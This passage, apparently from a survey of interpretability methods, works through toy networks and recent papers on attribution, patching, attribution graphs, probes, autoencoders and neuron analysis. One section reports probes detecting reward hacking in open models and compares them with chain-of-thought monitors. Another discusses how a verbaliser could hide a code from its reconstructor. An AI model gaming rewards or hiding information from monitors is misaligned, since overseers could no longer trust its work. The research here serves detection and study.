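Here z_ij is the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight from i to j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for any share assigned to constants in the network. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) contrasts this with gradients, which can shrink or explode as they pass through many layers.

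In network C at (1,1), the hidden units have values 2 and 1. They contribute 2 and −1 to the output, so these contributions are their relevances. The sign and the marker contribute equally to the first unit, so each gets 1 of its relevance. The second unit's −1 goes entirely to the marker. The totals are 1 for the sign and 1 − 1 = 0 for the marker, the same (1, 0) as before.

Other rules give different answers for C. The γ-rule, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe as useful for emphasising positive contributions, multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. With γ = 1, the units in C get relevances of 4/3 and −1/3, and the inputs get (2/3, 1/3). A rule that passes on only positive contributions gives all the relevance to the first unit, then splits it equally between the inputs, which get (0.5, 0.5). For A, all these rules give (1, 0).

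A score of 0.5 for the marker is hard to defend as a measure of what the output depends on, because C's output is the same with or without the marker. The score reflects how the marker feeds the first hidden unit as strongly as the sign does, but it leaves out the second unit, which cancels that effect. Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, have a similar defect. In the network f from earlier, by Sundararajan and colleagues, raising x2 can lower the output. They show that both methods still give x2 a score of 0, because the methods block negative signals passing backward through the network.

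Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need extra rules. Their attention layers calculate how much weight each word should give to the others, then multiply those words' values by the weights and add up the results. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so relevance has to be divided between them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions handled only the attention layers and skipped the layers between them. CP-LRP, an early version, treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values, while the newer AttnLRP gives half to each.

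*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one word is removed. On film reviews classified by BERT, CP-LRP matched leave-one-out better, even though AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete words. Holding the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers. Leave-one-out is a debatable standard, however, because, like other forms of occlusion, it fails when words are redundant.

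Relevance can also start from the difference between two logits. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces this difference back through every layer to investigate the mistakes of language models. This gives scores for hidden states as well as for the words of the prompt.

LRP takes about as long to compute as a plain gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a version that needs only one backward pass, with altered rules at certain layers. The harder part has been choosing and programming rules for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by following the record of operations that standard software already keeps for backpropagation.

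### Activation patching

None of the methods so far changes anything inside the network. Activation patching does. The investigator runs the model on two inputs, then runs it on the first input again with one internal value replaced by its value from the second run. The effect of that component is

effect = output with the replaced value − original output

For C, we can take the original scan, (1,1), and the same scan without the marker, (1,0). The hidden units have the values 2 and 1 on the original scan, and 1 and 0 on the scan without the marker.

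| First hidden unit taken from | Second hidden unit taken from | Output of C |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (1,1) | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Covering the marker at the input changes both units together, so the output stays at 1. Setting only the second unit to 0 raises the output to 2, which shows that on this scan the second unit cancels what the marker adds through the first. Occlusion and integrated gradients both gave the marker a score of 0, which correctly showed that it had no net effect on the output but did not reveal the cancellation.

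The intervention has a version of the unreal-input problem. No combination of sign and marker makes C output 2, because the first unit can reach 2 only when the marker has also switched on the second. The patched run helps show how the parts fit together, but C would never behave that way on a real scan.

Patching is also slow. Testing every component separately takes at least one forward pass for each, and a large model has a great many components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

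estimated effect = (value in second run − value in first run) × gradient with respect to that value

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The estimate is exact in C, where the second unit changes by −1 and the output's gradient with respect to it is −1, which gives +1. In deep networks the estimate can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a patch may be a large one.

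Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. The coefficient holds constant some quantities that an ordinary gradient lets vary, such as attention weights and the divisors in layers that rescale activations. It also corrects for double counting in products. If a network multiplies 2 by 3, each factor times its gradient is 6, so the two contributions add up to 12 even though the output is 6. RelP halves each contribution so that they add up to the output.

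Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They made 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swapped roles, then compared the effects estimated by RelP and attribution patching with those measured by activation patching. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention layers. These tests needed matched pairs of prompts and a one-word answer, so it is less clear how to use RelP on a long free-form reply. In a later comparison, *Pando* (2026) by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, RelP was the most helpful internals-based tool.

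### Should equivalent networks get the same explanation?

The table gives the scores of A and C at (1,1).

| Method | Network A | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Relevance, basic rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Relevance, γ-rule with γ = 1 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Relevance, positive contributions only | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

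A and C agree on every input without negative values, which includes every possible scan. They differ on (1, −1), where A outputs 1 and C outputs 0. Sundararajan and colleagues' networks f and g agree on all inputs. At (3,1), with baseline (0,0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, but Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, each give f and g different scores.

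They consider this a serious defect. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can produce different weights that compute the same function, perhaps only because the random starting point differed. The explanation of a patient's result shouldn't depend on which of those weights training produced. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) also warns that, without implementation invariance, scores may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure. The requirement remains standard, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its new method satisfies it.

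But the requirement also limits what the internals can contribute. If the scores depend only on the function the network computes, access to the internals just makes them faster to calculate, as with the plain gradient of an image. Without that access, integrated gradients with 50 points would take about 7.5 million precise queries for a 224 by 224 colour image, but would give the same information.

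Implementation invariance is the wrong requirement for an explanation of a network's mechanism. An explanation that has to be the same for A and C can't mention C's second hidden unit, because A doesn't have one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that without the requirement, scores may carry information about the architecture. That is a drawback for someone dividing credit among inputs, but an engineer working on the network needs this information. If the engineer makes C smaller by deleting its second unit, the remaining network is ReLU(x1 + x2), which outputs 1 for a healthy scan with a marker. The scores, which are the same for A and C, don't show that this edit is dangerous.

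However, an explanation that breaks the requirement doesn't necessarily reveal the mechanism. You et al. show this with the product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), which is 24. A network could multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. AttnLRP's halving rule gives 12 to each side of the final multiplication, then splits the pair's 12 equally between its two numbers. The scores are (6, 6, 12) in the first case and (12, 6, 6) in the second. The difference comes from the order of multiplication, but a reader would naturally conclude that x3 mattered twice as much as x1, or half as much. Setting any of the three to 0 reduces the output by the full 24, and integrated gradients gives each of them 8.

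One score per input cannot describe the steps a network takes to compute its output. An explanation of the mechanism has to include the hidden components. Methods that violate implementation invariance but still score only the inputs therefore need some other justification, such as being a quick estimate of another quantity.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains a single output by recording how much each component contributed to the next. For C at (1,1), the sign and the marker each contribute 1 to the first hidden unit, and the marker contributes 1 to the second. The first unit then contributes 2 to the output, and the second contributes −1. The graph therefore shows that the marker adds 1 to the output through the first unit and subtracts 1 through the second.

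A language model's individual hidden units are much harder to interpret, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore replaced some of these units before drawing the graph. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers, which process each word position separately. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations, a transcoder takes over a step of the computation, using features, few of which are active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average at each position.

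To explain one output, the software freezes the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. It also adds an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, so that the combined system gives exactly the same result. The contribution of one feature to another is then

contribution = activation of the first feature × the weight connecting them

Each feature's input is the sum of the contributions it receives. Since the full graph may have millions of connections, the software removes the least influential ones. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones.

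The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing the features' contributions in that model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

All this takes far more computation and human effort than calculating a gradient. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 AI chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Each graph then needs a backward pass for every active feature it includes, and someone has to interpret it.

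### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The attribution graph shows a different procedure with two main parallel parts. One part estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other part works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate what the researchers call a lookup table feature, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

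Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of selected features' activations. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as it would from adding 9 and 9. Suppressing the estimates of size disrupted the other path but not the last-digit path. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when the same logic would suggest 92, from 6 and 6.

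The lookup feature also worked in text that contained no visible sum. In an academic citation, the volume number was 36 and the journal's numbering started from 1959, so the publication year was 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature helps produce the last digit, because the researchers predicted the change and it occurred in a very different context.

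The evidence against the model's own account is less complete. The account is correct that the last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. The graph has no step for carrying the 1, but it covers only part of the computation, so a missing step is weaker evidence than a successful intervention. The interventions do show that estimates of size affect the answer, which the account omits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data.

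Carrying the 1 and combining an estimate with a last digit would give the same answer here. An implementation-invariant attribution could measure only how much each number mattered to the answer, which would be the same for any network that adds correctly.

### What the graph leaves unexplained

The graph explains the answer "95" but not how the model produced the sentence about carrying the 1. It also doesn't explain how the model recognised that a citation called for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave for future work.

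Other gaps come from the method. Because the software freezes the attention weights, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not how the model found the right word to copy. When they asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the correct option but did not show how the model identified that option as correct.

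Error nodes can hide even more. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder may also reach the right values by different steps from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that changes made to both had fairly similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

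Finally, the graphs show only active features. A feature that another one has switched off may be essential to the answer, but it won't appear unless researchers already suspect it and add it. The same applies to parts of a network that activate only on unusual inputs. For example, the second hidden unit of network D is off on every scan in the data, so a graph for any of those scans would leave it out.

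## How do the internals help explain a model as a whole?

An attribution graph explains one output. To explain a model in general, an investigator needs statements about its parts that hold across many inputs, such as "this unit detects printed text". Global methods that use only inputs and outputs, such as permutation importance, can't supply these statements.

Most methods that examine a model's parts record activations on inputs that someone chose, so their results depend partly on that choice. Only a few methods start from the weights instead.

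| Method | What it produces | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron labelling | A concept for each hidden unit | Activations on labelled examples |
| Concept vectors | A score for how a concept affects a class | Activations on examples of the concept, then gradients |
| Probes | A reading of one property | Activations on labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | A long list of features to label | Activations on a large body of unlabelled data |
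| Parameter decomposition | Simple pieces of the weights | Weights, plus data to judge which pieces matter |
| Jacobian lens | Words that an activation tends to lead to | Gradients averaged over many prompts, then an activation |
| Activation oracles | Answers to questions about activations | Activations |
| Natural language autoencoders | A written description of an activation | Activations |

### Labelling single units

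In 2017, David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, an early systematic way to label the units of image networks. It needs a collection of images in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. For each unit, software finds the activation level that the unit exceeds in only 0.5% of positions across the collection, and marks the regions above that level. It then compares those regions with the regions for each concept:

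overlap = area where the unit is active and the concept is present / area where at least one of these is true

Suppose a unit is active over 300 pixels, printed text covers 500, and they share 200. Together they cover 600 pixels, so the overlap is 200/600, or 1/3. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04.

The method can only find concepts that people have marked, and it ignores weaker activations. It also doesn't test whether the network's output depends on the unit.

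### Concept vectors

A network may spread a concept over several units. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore looks for a direction in a whole layer. The investigator collects examples of a concept, such as stripes, along with random examples, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side. For each input x from a class, such as zebras, the software calculates

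S(x) = (gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations at x) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive. To rule out chance results, the investigator repeats the procedure with different random examples and compares the scores with those of meaningless vectors.

Network C shows how much the examples matter. Its output is the first hidden unit minus the second, so the gradient with respect to the two units is always (1, −1). In the recorded scans, the units have the values (2, 1) with the marker and (0, 0) without it, so the concept vector for the marker points along (2, 1). S is then positive for every diseased scan and the TCAV score is 1, so the marker seems to raise the output.

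Now suppose the examples include all four combinations of sign and marker. The hidden values are (1, 1) and (2, 1) with the marker, and (0, 0) and (1, 0) without it. The boundary with the widest margin uses only the second unit, so v is (0, 1) and S is −1. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and the marker now seems to lower the output.

Both results are wrong, because the marker doesn't change C's output on any scan. The classifier finds the direction that best separates the examples, which may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. The average hidden values with the marker minus those without it are (1.5, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (1, 1). S is 0 along that direction, which is correct.

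### Probes

A probe tests only whether someone can read a property from the activations. A common form is

probability that the property is present = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations. Training sets w and b using examples with known answers, and the investigator then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples.

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, used probes to detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing it as intended. For example, a model told to solve a problem might copy a solution from memory instead. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks. Its researchers took a difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples, as in the calculation for C, to find a direction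 that accompanied the behaviour.

They compared their probes with a second language model that read the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This monitor is a demanding baseline because written reasoning can be very revealing. The probes caught cases that the monitor missed, and they worked on data well beyond their training examples. That doesn't show the probes are better overall, because the monitor may catch cases that the probes miss, and either may raise false alarms.

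Goodfire also looked for internet texts that strongly activated the direction. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. These texts suggest that the direction represents something broader than faulty code, but they don't show that it helps cause reward hacking.

### Represented and used

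For inputs without negative values, C's second hidden unit equals the marker. A probe that reports a marker whenever this unit is above 1/2 is therefore right on every possible scan. The unit represents the marker, yet C's output doesn't depend on the marker.

On the recorded scans, the same probe would also work perfectly on network A's only hidden unit, which receives no information about the marker. That unit carries the disease sign, and the sign and the marker always appear together in those scans. Testing the probe on (1,0) exposes the mistake, because A's unit is 1 but there is no marker. Testing it on more inputs won't show whether C's output depends on the marker, because the probe's reading of C is correct. Finding that out takes an intervention.

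Changing only the second unit isn't enough to show that the output depends on the marker, because the marker's effect remains in the first unit. The earlier patching experiment therefore showed only that the output depends on the second unit.

The right intervention changes every hidden value that carries the marker by the amount the marker would change it, and leaves the sign alone. On (1,1), this means replacing the hidden values (2, 1) with those from (1,0), which are (1, 0). The output stays at 1. On (0,1), this means replacing (1, 1) with (0, 0), and the output stays at 0. These two tests cover both values of the sign, so they show that the marker doesn't change the output on any scan.

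Here we could have changed the marker in the input. That is often impossible with a language model, because nobody can edit a single word to remove, say, an inclination to cheat. An investigator then has to change the activations directly. If the output doesn't change, the model may still carry the property somewhere the investigator missed. If the output does change, the investigator should check that an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have the same effect. A suitable test of Goodfire's direction would be to reduce it throughout the model and measure whether reward hacking becomes less common.

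### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of candidate features without anyone specifying them in advance. They became popular because single units in language models often seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small networks to study a possible cause. If most features are absent most of the time, a network can store more features than it has units, which is called superposition.

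For example, two units can hold three features if each feature gets its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read a feature by multiplying its direction by the activations, adding up the results and applying ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, because the other two sums are −0.5 and ReLU turns them into 0. If the first two are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The features interfere with each other, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. The second unit responds to two features, so a label for that unit alone would be misleading.

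A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the original directions. It turns the activations h into a longer list of feature values f, then rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(E·h + b), rebuilt h = D·f + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (sum of the feature values)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second favours explanations with few active features, and λ sets how strongly. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Its length is usually fixed, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied this approach to language model activations.

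A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading texts that strongly activate it. The label should be tested on new texts, since a reader can find a common theme in almost any small collection. Intruder detection tests whether the texts have a common theme at all. A judge sees several texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one.

Even when the penalty and error are both small, the features may not match the network's own parts. In C, the disease sign moves the hidden values by (1, 0), and the marker moves them by (1, 1). An autoencoder with these two directions, scaled to length 1, rebuilds every scan's activations perfectly. On a scan with both, the two feature values are 1 and 1.41, so the penalty is 2.41 times λ. But an autoencoder can add a third feature for "sign and marker together", pointing along (2, 1). That feature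 alone rebuilds the same activations with a value of 2.24, which lowers the penalty to 2.24 times λ. The autoencoder then has a feature for a combination that C doesn't represent separately. In a related problem called feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones.

A plausible label for a feature inside a network doesn't prove that the network learned that feature. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

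### Taking the weights apart

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for the parts of a network in its weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) contrasts this with methods that read activations, which are used to answer "what fired and what did it do?" on a given input but don't divide the model itself into reusable mechanisms.

Older work applied standard matrix factorisations, such as singular value decomposition, to weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that singular value decomposition can't separate mechanisms in superposition and handles only one layer at a time. The paper instead trained a set of components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible active on each input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method used a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computing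 resources it needed, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small but complete language model.

Their method writes each grid of weights as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the outgoing ones. In C's first layer, the first hidden unit has weights (1, 1) and the second has (0, 1). These can be split as follows:

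| | Weights into first unit | Weights into second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign piece | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Marker piece | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Sum | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

If we multiply the marker piece by any number m from 0 to 1, the output is ReLU(x1 + m·x2) − ReLU(m·x2), which equals x1 on every scan. Removing the piece therefore leaves a network that behaves like A. The decomposition correctly shows that C doesn't need the marker piece, even though the second unit represents the marker perfectly.

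A worse decomposition would treat the marker's two weights as separate pieces. Removing both doesn't change the output, but removing only one does. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, fully or partly. Both pieces count as necessary under this rule, so a preference for fewer necessary pieces favours treating the marker as a single piece.

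In practice, a second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each word position, from 0 to 1. The software turns down the pieces it considers unnecessary, partly at random and partly by searching for the most damaging combination. Training penalises

- changes in the model's output under both kinds of removal
- the number of necessary pieces, with an extra penalty for pieces that are necessary often
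- any part of the original weights that the pieces leave out.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. After training, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at each word position. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to "it" or to line breaks. Others worked together across several attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each have their own attention weights. For instance, two pieces directed attention to recent words in several heads, and removing one of them greatly reduced that attention. Feature splitting also seemed to be less of a problem. The number of pieces in use, counted slightly differently, stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 when the researchers increased the number available up to eightfold.

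The decomposition was far from exact, however. The original model had a cross-entropy error of 2.71. The error was 2.72 with all the pieces switched on, but 2.94 with only the necessary ones, which is about what the original model had after 12% of its training. The output stayed fairly close to the original when the search for damaging removals ran for 20 steps, but became completely different after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such searches isn't desirable, so it is unclear how much of this weakness is a fault.

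Although the pieces come from the weights, the necessity estimates are trained on text, so a mechanism that never affects the output on that text may not get a piece of its own. In network D, the unit that matches the 30-value pattern is off on every recorded scan, so nothing in those scans would lead this method to single it out. Someone who reads D's weights directly can find the unit and work out the pattern from the signs of its 30 weights. This is easy in a network with three hidden units or fewer, but not in one with billions of weights.

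Bushnaq and colleagues also measure representation and use separately. A piece's activation measures how strongly it responds to the incoming values, and its causal importance measures whether the output depends on it. The two can differ on a given input, because later parts of the network may suppress the effect of a piece that responds strongly.

### The Jacobian lens

Several newer methods express activations in words, so people don't have to label features. Anthropic researchers introduced one of them, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each word position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The lens takes these numbers at an intermediate layer and estimates which words they tend to make the model say, now or later.

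First, the software calculates how a small change in the residual stream h at one layer would change the final layer at the same position and all later ones. It averages these gradients over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a grid of numbers J. Then

word scores = softmax( W · norm(J·h) )

where norm rescales the result, W is the model's own final step for turning activations into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the final step directly, which works less well in early layers.

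In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in intermediate layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence.

They also tested whether the model used what the lens showed. When they asked it to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

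The researchers then split their activation vectors for various concepts into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So most of what the activations contained about a concept had little effect on whether the model named it, though it might still matter for other tasks. *J-Space*, an explainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lists three things to demand of any claimed representation: evidence that it has a causal role, a way to identify it, and evidence that the model uses it in different contexts.

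The lens averages effects across contexts, so it can miss a direction that makes a word more likely in half of them and equally less likely in the rest. The basic version also covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token (a word or word fragment). Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced some of the noise by calculating separate gradients for different clusters of activations and giving little weight to the clusters that produced poor readings.

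### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers written questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained copies of several language models for this purpose. To use one, an investigator records activations from the original model and writes a question with a placeholder for each of them, such as "Is this positive sentiment?" Near the start of the oracle's processing, the software adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

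new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so the oracle gets its direction but not its original size.

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the original model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and tasks where the oracle had to predict the words before or after the activations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one H100 chip.

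An oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text, as any reader could. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), this makes oracles hard to evaluate. A correct answer reached this way shows only that the text was recoverable, not what the model did with it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about 100 invented people, then recording activations from the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names. The answers weren't in that sentence. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles must have got some information from the activations that wasn't in the text, but were still wrong most of the time. The open models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about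 these people.

Oracles also tend to answer when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from an oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

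Karvonen and colleagues call their approach "black-box interpretability", because an oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer or how the original model works. The oracle reads the original model's internals, but it is itself a model that nobody fully understands.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and a leading question may prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems by using text as the middle layer of an autoencoder. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

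‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to small errors more likely.

Both models start as copies of the one under study. When the researchers trained them without preparation, the verbaliser produced nonsense. So they first trained both on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. After this initial training, the two models together explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 60% and 80%.

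The formula doesn't require the description to be true. For network C, a verbaliser could write "no marker" whenever the marker was present and "marker" whenever it was absent. The reconstructor would learn this reversed code and rebuild every activation perfectly, although every statement about the marker was false. Two large language models could develop much subtler codes. The verbaliser could also quote much of the original text, which would help the reconstructor without explaining what the model was doing. And a description can contain false details that the reconstructor ignores.

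Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The activations rebuilt from the altered text were only slightly worse, so the text's ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. The extra training also keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier writing style, which makes a hidden code less likely.

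False details were common, however. One description claimed that a text about Korean history mentioned a historical source that it did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved, which is direct evidence that better reconstruction doesn't ensure truth. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring words. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, which people can verify by reading it. Claims about what the model inferred or planned are much harder to check.

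Interventions can help test whether a description of a model's activations is accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

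In another test, the edited text never named the desired answer. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the result produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description identified something the model used, because the edit changed a reason and the answers changed accordingly.

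Each description covers one activation, so researchers have to compare descriptions from many texts to learn about a model in general. This takes a lot of compute because describing each activation requires hundreds of tokens of output. The descriptions also don't reveal the algorithm that produced an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test with other methods.

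### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Many of these methods might be unnecessary if a network's hidden units, often called neurons, were easy to understand, but researchers long assumed they weren't. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations.

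A neuron can be mixed without superposition. C's first hidden unit responds to both the sign and the marker, even though C has two hidden units for only two features. So mixed neurons alone aren't evidence that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job grows outwards. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

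Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show how much the definition matters with a neuron in a Llama model that makes "John" more likely both when a prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to do two jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the output. By the output standard, they found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

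*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim easier to test by describing results that would have counted against it. Neurons might rarely have had identifiable roles, or they might have responded strongly to many inputs that no short description covers. The descriptions might also have been too vague to predict when neurons activate.

Their tests on another Qwen model mostly favoured neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations predicted from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable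 damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

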